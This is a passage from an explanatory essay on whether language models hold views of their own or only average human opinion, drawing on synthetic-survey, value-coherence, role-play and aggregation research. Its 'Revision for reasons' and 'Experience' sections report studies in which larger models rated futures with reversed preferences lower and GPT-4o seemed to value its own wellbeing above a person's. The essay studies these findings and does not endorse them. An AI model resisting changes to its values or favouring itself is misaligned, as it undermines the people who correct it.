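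The researchers then tested whether the order of facts in a profile matters. They took 200 respondents, shuffled their demographic and ideological details 100 times, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer for them after each shuffle. The gap between the highest and lowest share of support ranged from 6 points, on increasing border patrols, to 20 points, on allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life.

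Those gaps are between the two most extreme results out of 100. The standard deviations were between 1.3 and 4 points, so a typical shuffle changed the result much less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model, and newer ones may be steadier. But even a 4-point shift is as large as many real changes in public opinion, and the people in the profiles were the same in every shuffle.

### Why some studies find exaggeration and others find compression

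Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center compared digital twins with Pew's own surveys and found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers seem nearly universal. Pew isn't neutral, since it interviews only real people and objects to replacing them with AI on ethical as well as scientific grounds.

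This seems to contradict the two later Verasight studies, which found differences that were too small. Much of the conflict may come from how researchers collect the answers. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, and the parties are equally large. A model underestimates the difference and gives each Democrat a 60% chance of supporting the policy and each Republican a 40% chance. The results then depend on whether the researcher asks for these probabilities or asks for one answer per person and gets the more likely one.

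| | Democrats in support | Republicans in support | Gap | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real survey | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 50% |
| One answer per simulated person | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% |
| Stated probabilities | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 50% |

The same model exaggerates the gap under one method and compresses it under the other, yet the national total is correct both times. A real chatbot's answers would rarely be as extreme as those in the middle row, because profiles differ in more than party. But post-trained models tend to repeat their most likely answer, as GPT-4o did when researchers asked it for a 70-to-30 split.

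The evidence mostly fits this explanation. In the study by Shor and colleagues, models chose one answer to each question for each person. When the researchers used all 30 answers to place people on a left-to-right scale, 26 of 27 models put the two parties further apart than they really were. Verasight also asked for single answers in its first study, and Futurism, a news site, reports that the model greatly exaggerated one group's disapproval of Trump. In its fourth study and its Senate forecasts, Verasight asked for probabilities and found compression. Asking for single answers also tends to produce nearly universal answers like Pew's.

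The compression in Verasight's fourth study, which affected the parties but not Black voters, young people or college graduates, may have another cause. Race, age and education came directly from the census records, but the company estimated party, ideology and past vote, using a separate statistical model for each. This may have produced too many Democrats with conservative views or a past vote for Trump. Such profiles would pull the simulated Democrats towards the middle even if the language model answered sensibly for each one.

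Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten US and Canadian surveys, prompting the models with descriptions of people. Depending on the topic, the models either compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups. They tended to exaggerate differences by education, sex and race, but erased differences in people's reports of access to services and other experiences. They also rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. A difference in method between studies can't explain why results vary by topic within one study. Perhaps they vary because people write much more about how some groups disagree than about who has trouble getting services.

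In the same study, the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. To see how this can happen, suppose that a model has the overall average right. Let r be the correlation between its predicted group differences and the real ones, and let k be the typical size of its differences divided by the typical size of the real ones. Compared with using the overall average for everyone, the model's differences reduce the squared error only if

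k < 2r

If r is 0.79, as in the Senate study, the predicted differences improve accuracy unless they are more than about 1.6 times the real size. If r is 0.3, they reduce accuracy unless they are less than 0.6 times the real size. When predictions of how groups differ are uncertain, understating the differences causes less error than exaggerating them. In the town example, Model B had r = 1 and k = 2, so its predictions for drivers and non-drivers were exactly as far off as Model A's.

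Ratto's comparison is demanding because someone who needs a simulation doesn't usually have the survey's real average. Some of the models' disadvantage may have come from getting the overall level wrong. Still, the result means that a table of group differences from a simulated survey can be worse than no table. The errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

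### Asking for the disagreement directly

Defenders of these systems reply that models contain more information about disagreement than the usual methods reveal. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, tested this with 144 moral scenarios that 727 Americans had rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). They compared the spread of these ratings with several estimates from each of four models. For the usual method, they asked a model for a rating 500 times and treated the replies as if they came from 500 people. For the others, they asked it directly for the share of people who would choose each rating, or for the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings.

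Asking a model outright for the distribution of ratings generally worked better, and asking it the same question repeatedly was among the weakest methods. But the best way to ask varied by model. GPT-5 did well when it stated the share for each rating, while GPT-3.5 did badly at that and did better when it gave a mean and standard deviation. Qwen3-32B, an open model, gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. A researcher with a new model would therefore need some real survey data to find out which method to trust.

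The comparison also favours asking for a distribution outright, because the researchers asked for the model's own moral rating of each scenario in the repeated method but asked about human participants in the other prompts. Some of the improvement may come from asking about people, as in the norm studies, rather than from asking for a distribution.

Another weakness of using a mean and standard deviation is that the researchers turned them into a bell-shaped curve, which has only one peak. For the earlier group of five people who answered 0, 1, 8, 8 and 9, that curve would peak near 5, although nobody gave an answer close to 5. Dillion and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that allows for two peaks, which was among the best methods for Qwen3-32B but not for the GPT models.

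More importantly, a correct distribution for a whole country doesn't show who holds which view. When the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B the demographic profiles of 16,000 people in 32 countries and asked for each person's views on family life, its answers had a correlation of 0.28 with the real ones. The models were fairly good at predicting which questions divide people but poor at predicting their own errors, so users can't rely on a model to flag its own mistakes.

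Verasight's fourth study already asked for probabilities, so it shows how much improving the prompts can add. Having the model reason about each person's background before answering cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. In a variant, Verasight asked the model to research a question and estimate the national result directly, then moved the simulated people's answers halfway towards that estimate. This helped with recent events, but it can't correct how subgroups compare with one another, because it adds the same amount to every person's log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of an answer divided by the chance of not giving it). If a simulated Democrat's odds of supporting a policy were twice a Republican's before the adjustment, they are still twice as high afterwards.

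### Signals inside the model

Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, look for the missing information inside the model instead of in its answers. They studied seven open models and national elections in six countries. They gave each model statements of the parties' positions, taken from websites that help voters choose a party, and trained a simple classifier to recognise each party from the model's internal activity as it processed them. This gave them a direction for each party in the model's internal space. They used these directions to find the parts of the network that make a party's name more or less likely to appear.

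They then gave the model descriptions of voters and measured how strongly each description activated those parts. They averaged the measurements over many descriptions to estimate each group's party preferences, then compared the estimates with election surveys. For comparison, they also estimated preferences from the probabilities the model gave to each party's name as the next word.

The internal estimates were often closer to the surveys. The gains were largest for traits such as age, education and employment in the United States and Britain, and smaller or absent for some other traits and countries. In most countries, the internal method had a greater advantage in post-trained models than in their pre-trained versions. This fits the earlier evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers, and suggests that some information about disagreement remains inside the model.

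The practical benefit is harder to judge. For some results, Ball and colleagues show how much the error would fall if a researcher used the internal estimate wherever it was better, but nobody can know where it is better without the survey. They suggest using the internal estimate when the model's output probabilities are spread widely over the options, which can be checked without a survey, but the statistical analysis behind this rule concentrated on cases where the internal estimate had already proved better. A fair test would be to fix the rule in advance and apply it to new elections. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the method requires access to a model's internal workings, which companies don't usually give for their best models.

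An internal estimate that is more accurate than the output probabilities may still be far from the survey results, and Ball and colleagues recommend using the method to complement surveys, not to replace them. They also caution against reading the internal signals as the model's own politics, since the signals reflect associations the model learned in training between kinds of people and political parties.

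## Whether a model has a standpoint of its own

A model can contain detailed associations between kinds of voters and political parties without favouring a party itself. The second premise of the argument against a distinct intelligence is a similar claim about opinion in general, that an average of other people's views is nobody's standpoint. Since many of a model's replies are not averages, defenders of the premise need a broader claim, that no reply to a question of opinion expresses a judgement the model itself holds.

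It is hard to say what it means for a model to "hold" a judgement. When a person holds a judgement, it usually stays the same when the question is reworded and fits reasonably well with their other judgements. It can differ from what they were taught, and they revise it when given good reasons. On a more demanding view, it must also rest on experience or on having something to lose. Experiments on language models are relevant to several of these conditions, but their results conflict.

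### Reporting a view and asserting one

A direct estimate of a group's mean rating, however accurate, is a report about the group rather than an assertion about what the group rated. Similarly, "Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a true report about people, even though Sydney is not the capital. A survey of opinion could confirm that many people hold this belief, but not that the belief is correct.

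Models can distinguish their own answers from their predictions of the majority's to some extent, since the two differed about 10% of the time in Nguyen and colleagues' study. But this doesn't show that a model holds the view it gives as its own, because a program that looked up the majority view and reversed it at random on one statement in ten would produce the same figure.

Questions about norms make it hard to tell a model's own view from a report of other people's views, because "kissing at the movies is inappropriate" may itself be a report that people there would disapprove. Moral and political questions make the difference clearer, since someone can oppose the death penalty while knowing that most of their neighbours support it. One test is to tell the model about a new poll. If the poll alone changes its answer from "the death penalty is wrong" to "the death penalty is right", the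 first answer was probably a report phrased as an assertion.

### Stability across wordings and roles

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international surveys. It varied the format without changing the meaning, by reversing the order of options such as "very important" to "not at all important" and by having the model reply with either a number or the words. All five models changed some of their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the surveys.

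They also tested the models on a practical task, rating job applicants' cover letters. GPT-4o rewrote the letters in contrasting pairs, such as one with an individualist tone and one with a collectivist tone. The ratings depended on whether a model saw the letters together or separately, and on whether the prompt cast it as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Asking the model to explain itself before giving a rating produced some of the largest shifts. The change of role is the weakest of these tests, because a hiring manager and a career coach might reasonably look for different things in a letter.

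The comparison with countries may make the models look worse than they are. A country's figure is an average of many people's answers, and these averages differ far less than individuals do. Two neighbours in Lyon can disagree by more than France and Germany do. People's answers also change with the order and wording of the options, and Khan and colleagues took their manipulations from research on human surveys. Their results are good evidence that one questionnaire in one format reveals little about a model's views. But they didn't have the same people answer in both formats, so their results don't show that models are less steady than people.

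A newer study, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), found more stability, at least on one questionnaire. Eight models from six companies each took an 18-item psychological test ten times. The test measures whether a person sees the world as good, safe, enticing and alive, and each model's scores varied little between runs. Adding the instruction "You are a philosopher" or "You are an AI agent" did not affect any of the four scores, and "You are a tax accountant" produced only small shifts.

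On a second survey, with 42 questions on topics including human nature, authority and the source of morality, the same instructions had larger effects. Telling the model it was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes had the largest effect. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care changed more than half of the model's positions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the first test measures something like a stable disposition, while the second is more sensitive to the role the model is given. The answer formats could also explain the difference. The second survey makes the model choose between named positions, so a slight change in its probabilities can flip an answer, whereas a rating on the first test's six-point scale can move by a single point.

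A role prompt is also an instruction to answer as somebody else. A model that follows it hasn't necessarily changed its views, just as an actor who voices a tax evader's opinions on stage hasn't changed theirs. Shifts caused by reversing a list of options are stronger evidence against the model having a standpoint of its own, because nobody has asked for a different point of view.

### Coherence and how cheaply it comes

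In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have values in a meaningful sense. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often each model picked each option.

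The researchers then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

Next, they tried to summarise each model's choices with a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how much the model favours it. Their version gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts the probability of choosing x over y as

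P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If x has an average utility one point higher than y, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The fit improved as models grew larger. The numbers also had some predictive value outside the forced choices. Asked an open question, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

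Some of the preferences were disturbing. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. Khan and colleagues retested GPT-4o on the same 11 countries and found that it favoured some over others when given a four-point scale with no middle option. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", it chose that for every pair.

The ranking of lives may have been an artefact. Someone who thinks all lives are equal but has to choose between them hundreds of times will also leave a pattern, which may reflect only a habit of breaking ties. But the neutral answer isn't obviously more revealing. Post-training may have taught the model to give it, much as a person may deny a prejudice that shows in their choices, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o might deny such preferences if asked outright. The retest also covered only one model and one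 topic, and it doesn't challenge the finding that large models' choices between hundreds of outcomes, including ones about parrots and property rights, contain few cycles.

A more basic problem is that a summary of many people's views can be perfectly coherent. Suppose a polling company asks thousands of people to rate all 500 outcomes, and ranks them by mean rating. The ranking can't contain a cycle, because it orders outcomes by a single number. It would pass the test better than any model, although nobody would say that it has values. We can conclude from a low rate of cycles that a model isn't choosing at random, but not whether it has a standpoint or has only absorbed an average.

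*Utility Engineering* measures each preference by combining one model's answers to several versions of a question. This averaging also helps to explain how models could look coherent in one study and erratic in the other. If a model always picked whichever option came first, swapping the order and combining the results would produce a 50-50 split, and the model would seem indifferent rather than inconsistent.

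### Simulated philosophers

Another claim of coherence comes from *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025), a study of simulated people. It started from an existing survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. Most of the statements concerned scientific realism, roughly the view that science describes the world as it really is. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo impersonate each participant. The prompt gave details such as field and years of experience for physicists, and the declared position for philosophers.

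The simulated physicists' mean rating of a statement differed from the real physicists' mean by 8.4 points on average, and the gap for philosophers was 8.9 points. The simulated people were somewhat less inclined to realism than the real ones. They also scored higher for coherence on a scale from 0 to 50, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera write that one might "provocatively suggest that machines are better philosophers than humans".

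The suggestion depends heavily on the score. To calculate it, the researchers reversed the ratings of statements that oppose realism, took the standard deviation of each person's ratings, averaged these over the group and subtracted the result from 50. Three invented respondents show which patterns of ratings raise the score.

| Respondent | Ratings after reversal | Standard deviation | Coherence score |
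|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced realist | all 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Someone who answers 50 to everything | all 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Someone who believes in electrons but doubts physical theories | half 100, half 20 | 40 | 10 |

The person with no opinion scores the same as the convinced realist. The third respondent scores worst, despite holding entity realism, a recognised philosophical position that the paper itself describes. The simulated people's ratings of a statement usually clustered around a central value, while real people's ratings spread across the scale or piled up at one end. Some of the simulated people's extra coherence may therefore come from giving bland answers.

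Even a better score would have measured the consistency of characters the researchers had assigned. A novelist can write a consistent realist and a consistent anti-realist in the same chapter, so that consistency would not show that the model has a standpoint of its own.

### Departures from the sources

A summary is supposed to follow its sources, so a view that departs from them may be the model's own. As a group, the eight models in the worldview study scored lower than 5,171 human adults on all four scales, describing the world as less good, less safe, less enticing and, above all, less alive. They also gave the same answers on about half of the 119 positions in the second survey, agreeing, for instance, that the sociopolitical order is unjust and that life is worth living. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed collectivism.

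To find out where the bleakness came from, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the first test to two versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The version with only pre-training scored within the human range for good, safe and alive, and just below it for enticing. The post-trained version scored clearly lower on the first three. The researchers suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in all sorts of requests may come to represent the world as more dangerous.

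This fits the other evidence that post-training moves a model away from the mixture of human views. But the result comes from only one pair of models, and the human comparison group was self-selected and mostly American.

A departure from the sources can also be a mistake. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' descriptions of national cultures with survey data on six dimensions, such as individualism. The models placed every country close to the middle on nearly all of the dimensions, while the surveys put many countries far from it. This is more plausibly an error than a conviction that all nations are alike.

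OpenAI's result on the unit distance problem is a much better example of a view that differs from the sources, because it contradicted expert opinion. It also has a proof that anyone with enough training can check. The low scores for whether the world is safe have no comparable support.

### What post-training adds

Some developers openly try to give their models a character. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have and is central to their training, though the company warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations and placed the values Claude expressed on four axes, one of which ran from emotional warmth to rigour. The researchers hope to trace differences between models to differences in training.

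A character instilled by training would look more like a standpoint if it carried over to situations unlike those in the training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report that this can happen. They trained models on conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma, on documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. All three improved the models' behaviour in tests quite unlike the training material. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others was more effective.

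The company's later assessment is less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports are consistent, because the earlier one describes the methods that worked best. But if a value appears only in conversations like the ones used to teach it, the model has learned how to respond in those conversations, and is closer to the candidate who knows what the examiners want than to a person of principle.

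It's also unclear how much of any shared outlook comes from companies' choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar preferences, even across model families. They suspect this is because the models are pre-trained on overlapping text. Similar post-training could also explain it, since most companies want their assistants to be helpful and harmless. Comparing finished assistants can't separate these two explanations.

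### Revision for reasons

To count as a judgement, a model's response should change when there is good reason, rather than stay fixed or shift with every change in the conversation. None of the studies of values and worldviews tests this directly, but some of their results are relevant.

A model's stated views can shift without any argument. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had two copies of the same model talk to each other for 60 messages, with an open-ended prompt and no task. Afterwards, the models rated the world as better, safer, more enticing and more alive. They became less likely to endorse mechanistic explanations and more likely to endorse moral relativism and the idea that nature is conscious. In four of the seven models, the conversations drifted into meditative and symbolic language, which researchers call the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

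The models' answers changed because of the text that came before them, including the researchers' own opening prompt. Nobody had supplied evidence that the world is safe, which is the kind of reason friends would ask about if a person came home from a long retreat with similar changes of outlook.

Khan and colleagues found that asking a model to reason before rating a cover letter could change the rating substantially. This shows that written reasoning affects the rating, but not that it makes the rating better. If reasoning corrected hasty judgements, the ratings should also vary less when the format changes, which the experiment didn't test.

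Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how much utility the model gave to those futures. Larger models tended to rate such a future lower when the reversed preference was stronger. The scenarios gave no reason for the reversal, so the result seems closer to stubbornness than to conviction.

A direct test would be to give the model a good argument and a bad one for the same conclusion, matched for length and tone, and check whether only the good one changes its answer.

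### Experience and something at stake

The demanding view holds that a standpoint comes from living in a particular place in the world, where being wrong has consequences. No questionnaire can check whether a model meets this condition. On this view, a model that has read about rent control still lacks the standpoint of a tenant, whose opinion comes from paying rent and who may have to move out if the policy fails.

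In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o seemed to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which defenders of models might cite as evidence of a standpoint. This finding came from forced choices like those that produced the ranking of nationalities, and it may have the same weakness. Any character in a story can also state a preference for its own wellbeing.

Requiring someone to have a personal stake in a question before they can have a standpoint on it is too strict. Most people have opinions about events they never experienced, such as the French Revolution, and courts require judges to step aside from cases in which they have a personal stake because they expect better judgement from someone without one. A more careful version of the condition requires only that something in life matters to the person. A judge with no interest in a case can still damage their reputation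 or feel guilty over a bad ruling. Current models probably fail this version too, although that depends on whether anything matters to them, which is unsettled.

### Outputs without intentions

The conditions so far assume that a model's outputs mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

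Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their argument with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call her statement false, even though her listeners would naturally understand it in the sense that makes it true. They conclude that her intention determines what she said. They then extend the point to all language. A string of sounds or letters could have any meaning, conventions give it a particular one, and the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply. If Sita says there is something in the boot, what she has said depends on whether she is speaking British or Canadian English.

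One objection is that a model can borrow its meanings. People who never met Aristotle can refer to him by using his name as others do, and perhaps a model trained on human text does the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that people defer to others in this way only in unusual cases, such as when they repeat an overheard sentence about a bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. Normally, they argue, someone who says "bat" has to have one kind in mind.

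The reply works better for isolated sentences than for answers. When a researcher asks for an average rating from 0 to 9 and a model replies "6", the question determines what the number means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye partly allow for this, since they set aside outputs that take their meaning from a user's prompt when they discuss the word "tall". The premise about intentions is also open to dispute. Lopez-Sola and colleagues say a model has a "belief" when treating it as if it believed something helps to explain and predict its behaviour, and one could define intentions in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably answer that such a thin notion of intention can't determine what a word refers to.

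If a model's outputs have no literal meaning, they aren't assertions, but they aren't reports or summaries of human opinion either. Someone who accepts this argument must also reject the premise that the outputs average human *views*, and treat them more like readings on an instrument. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do accept that people can gain knowledge from the outputs.

### Roles without an actor

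According to a second position, the outputs have meaning, but the model does not hold the views they express. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds set out this position in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* and illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a model in the same role need not have chosen one. If the user asks for the answer at the end and then regenerates the response, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. On this view, an opinion in a chat is likewise something a character would say at that point.

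Work at Anthropic supports part of this account. Anthropic's *persona selection model* treats human-like behaviour as the default result of training on human text, rather than something developers have to add. In the podcast *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), Lindsey says models are trained to play a character and can slip out of it into other, rogue ones.

The best objection to calling the assistant character only a role is that a model, unlike an actor, may have no life outside the role. When people say that an actor is only playing a villain, they mean that the actor is a different person with other opinions. If the assistant character governs nearly everything a model does, and no hidden self disagrees with it, then "it's only a role" is much less convincing, and the character's judgements would be the only candidates for the model's own.

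Lopez-Sola and colleagues go further and propose that a model has a worldview beneath the roles it plays. Two models could play equally helpful assistants, yet one might advise forgiving someone who behaved badly and the other might advise caution, because they differ on whether people are basically good. The scores that stayed the same across different identities support this, but those that rose after an aimless conversation count against it, since whatever lies beneath the roles seems fairly easy to change.

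### A position behind the neutrality

Other critics think models have too much of a viewpoint and that their neutral tone hides it. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) criticize the word "bias". Bias is a deviation from some standard, and in a hiring decision the law may supply one. There is no agreed standard for an essay or a piece of advice, so calling it biased leaves out the most important information, the standard it deviates from. They prefer to ask what position the text comes from.

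The idea comes from feminist philosophy. Donna Haraway mocked the "god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Sandra Harding argued that inquiry becomes more objective when it examines the relation between the knower and what they study. Standpoint theory, the tradition they helped to shape, has explained why marginalised people receive less credibility than they deserve. Murray-Rust and colleagues address the opposite problem, because they think models receive more credibility than they deserve.

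Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that every model speaks from somewhere. Its position builds up in layers, from the training text through the tuning, the developer's standing instructions and the application to the conversation itself. They reject the way vendors present models as even-handed tools with no position, which amounts to speaking from nowhere. They also reject Neuman's suggestion that models speak from everywhere, since models represent many social identities without inhabiting any one of them, and that this gives models a moral standpoint no individual can have. Murray-Rust and colleagues also distinguish the position of the people who made the model, the position those people intended it to take, and the position it takes in use. Claude's constitution states the intended position, and Anthropic acknowledges in a warning about it that the position in use may differ.

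Karpathy's example of the phrase "a debated question" shows that a neutral tone can reflect a choice, because somebody at the company decided which topics are open to debate. A user who reads the phrase as a fact about the world overlooks that decision.

The main objection is that even a world map has a position in this sense. It has to put some place at the centre, and people can reasonably argue about which, but the map doesn't judge that place to be the most important. Murray-Rust and colleagues largely accept this. They say that models are not accountable speakers, and they don't claim that models have lived experience, which the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins treats as a criterion of meaning. The "position" they attribute to models is therefore weaker than a standpoint.

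This also shows why two common criticisms of chatbots are hard to combine. One is that a chatbot has no standpoint and merely recycles what people have written, and the other is that it has a hidden standpoint and presents it as neutral. If "standpoint" means judgements that the system holds, they can't both be true of the same answers. A critic can consistently say that the answers have a slant that the model doesn't hold, but must then explain the slant by something else, such as the training text or the company's instructions.

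The two criticisms also call for different remedies. Under the first, a town council that uses a model to summarise residents' comments should check whether the summary matches the comments. Under the second, it should also ask who decided what counts as balanced, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still favour one side by ending with its argument.

### Whether people would pass

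People learn most of their opinions from parents, friends, teachers and books. If views learned from others couldn't be one's own, hardly anyone would have a standpoint, so the fact that a model learned its views from people doesn't show that it lacks one. Nor does the fact that a company shaped those views, since families and schools shape children on purpose too.

People also do badly on strict versions of the other conditions. The studies that Pizzochero and Dellaferrera cite link people's philosophical judgements to the wording and order of questions, and to their personality, their generation and how much alcohol they have drunk. The physicists in their survey scored lower for coherence than the imitations of them. People sometimes give reasons only after they have decided. A test that models fail and people pass must therefore require only a reasonable degree of stability and coherence,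 and it should put the same questions to both.

Even if the scores came out equal, a model would still differ from a person in how it carries changes of mind between conversations. Someone who changes their mind about the death penalty normally still holds the new view the next day, remembers the old one, and may have to explain the change to people who heard it. A conversation doesn't alter a model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets, so the next user gets the same model as before unless the software carries the earlier text over. A model can defend and qualify a judgement within a conversation much as a person would, but it may be defending opposite judgements to thousands of people at once, and none of those conversations requires it to reconcile them.

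## What would make an aggregate an intelligence in its own right

A court with several judges also has to turn conflicting views into one ruling, and people treat the ruling as the court's own even when some judges disagree. A poll combines far more opinions than a court does, but nobody treats the result as the poll's own opinion. Cases like these help test the last premise of each argument.

The argument for a distinct intelligence depends on the premise that a system is more than an average if it beats every member of a group. Galton's cards and the chess models show that this is false. The argument against depends on the premise that a system without a standpoint can only summarise, which is also false. A pocket calculator has no standpoint, but when it multiplies 7,919 by 6,841, the result doesn't summarise anybody's views. A critic can reply that calculators aren't intelligent either,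 but the example still shows that lacking a standpoint doesn't make a system's output a summary. Both sides need a better account of what separates a system from the people whose views went into it.

### Five criteria and five cases

There are at least five candidates, in roughly rising order of strength:

1. The system does better than each member of the group.
2. It does better than the members' pooled answer, such as their mean or majority vote.
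3. It answers questions that no member considered.
4. It keeps its judgements consistent with one another.
5. It has aims and acts on its judgements to pursue them.

The table applies them to a language model and to four older ways of combining people's views. One is the 1999 internet chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and "the World", tens of thousands of people who voted on each move.

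| | Beats each member | Beats the pooled answer | Answers new questions | Consistent | Has aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | Usually, at estimating the group's mean | No, it is the pooled answer | No | Not always | No |
| Prediction market | Often | Sometimes | Only if someone offers a contract | Roughly | No |
| Jury | Often | Sometimes, after discussion | Rarely | Usually | A verdict, which the court asks for |
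| The World | Nearly all of them, probably | Probably, after shared analysis | Yes | Partly | Winning |
| Language model | On some tasks | On some tasks | Yes | Partly | Disputed |

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and observers read a price of 63 cents as a 63% chance. The price can be more accurate than the average trader's belief because confident traders stake more. Trading also keeps prices consistent. If contracts on the only two candidates in a race cost 60 and 55 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.15, pay out $1 whoever wins and keep the difference. These trades push the total back towards $1. So a market can meet the fourth criterion, at least roughly, although all the aims belong to the traders.

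A jury can do better than its first vote because the jurors talk. A juror who noticed that a witness couldn't have seen the street from her window may change the other eleven jurors' minds. The World, the team of voters who played chess against Kasparov, also discussed its decisions. Voters had a day for each move, four young players published recommendations, and others shared analysis on a message board. Kasparov won after 62 moves and about four months. The voters often followed one of the four, Irina Krush, so some of the World's skill was hers. A team that votes on each move separately can also start an attack one day and abandon it the next. The shared analysis helped to prevent that, so of the human cases, the World comes closest to a player with a plan.

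Language models have a mixed record. OpenAI's model did better than the pooled opinion of mathematicians on the unit distance problem, but on American norms, people's estimates still improved on the models'. Models constantly answer questions that nobody has considered, but this is weak evidence of intelligence, since even a straight line through a child's heights at four and eight gives an answer for age six. Consistency and aims are harder criteria, and philosophers have studied both in groups of people.

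### When majorities contradict themselves

Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer money. He owes it only if there was a valid contract (p) and he broke it (q).

| | p: valid contract | q: he broke it | p and q: he owes money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A group's majority views can contradict one another even when each member's views are consistent. In *Collective Wisdom*, the philosopher Christian List illustrates this problem, the discursive dilemma, with a simplified example from the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, which was debating whether to have two legislative chambers. One third of the members wanted to destabilise the regime and opposed two chambers because they thought this would stabilise it. Another third wanted stability and supported two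 chambers to achieve it. The remaining third wanted stability but opposed two chambers because they thought this would undermine it. Majorities therefore wanted stability and believed that two chambers would bring it, yet a majority opposed them. The Assembly voted only on whether to have two chambers, which kept the contradiction out of its official decisions.

Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't remove the difficulty. Franz Dietrich and List proved that, for suitably connected propositions, no acceptable procedure can guarantee consistent results while meeting three modest conditions:

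- It works for every combination of consistent individual views.
- It gives a verdict on every proposition.
- Its verdict on each proposition depends only on what the members think about that proposition, in the same way for all propositions.

The only procedures that meet all three let one fixed person decide everything, or always do the opposite of what that person thinks.

A group therefore has to relax one of the conditions. Majority voting gives consistent judgments if the members can be ordered from left to right so that the supporters of each proposition are all on one side of its opponents, but real groups often can't be ordered this way. The judges could require more than a two-thirds majority, but they would often reach no decision. Or they could give up the third condition by voting only on p and q and deriving the rest. The court would then rule that the builder owes the money,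 although two of its three judges think he doesn't.

With three premises, a court can even reach a conclusion that all its judges reject. Suppose each of three judges rejects a different premise and accepts the other two. Each premise then passes by two votes to one, so the court accepts all three premises, although no judge does.

Voting on each premise and deriving the conclusion can be more accurate than voting on the conclusion directly. Suppose 101 judges each have a 60% chance of being right about each of two premises, all independently, and both premises are true. A judge accepts the conclusion only if they accept both premises, which happens 36% of the time. A majority vote on the conclusion would then be right about once in 500 cases, while majority votes on the premises would lead to the right conclusion about 96% of the time. However, members can manipulate the result by misreporting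 their views on the premises. If the French Assembly had voted on the premises, opponents of two chambers would have had a reason to lie about their views on stability.

### Groups as agents

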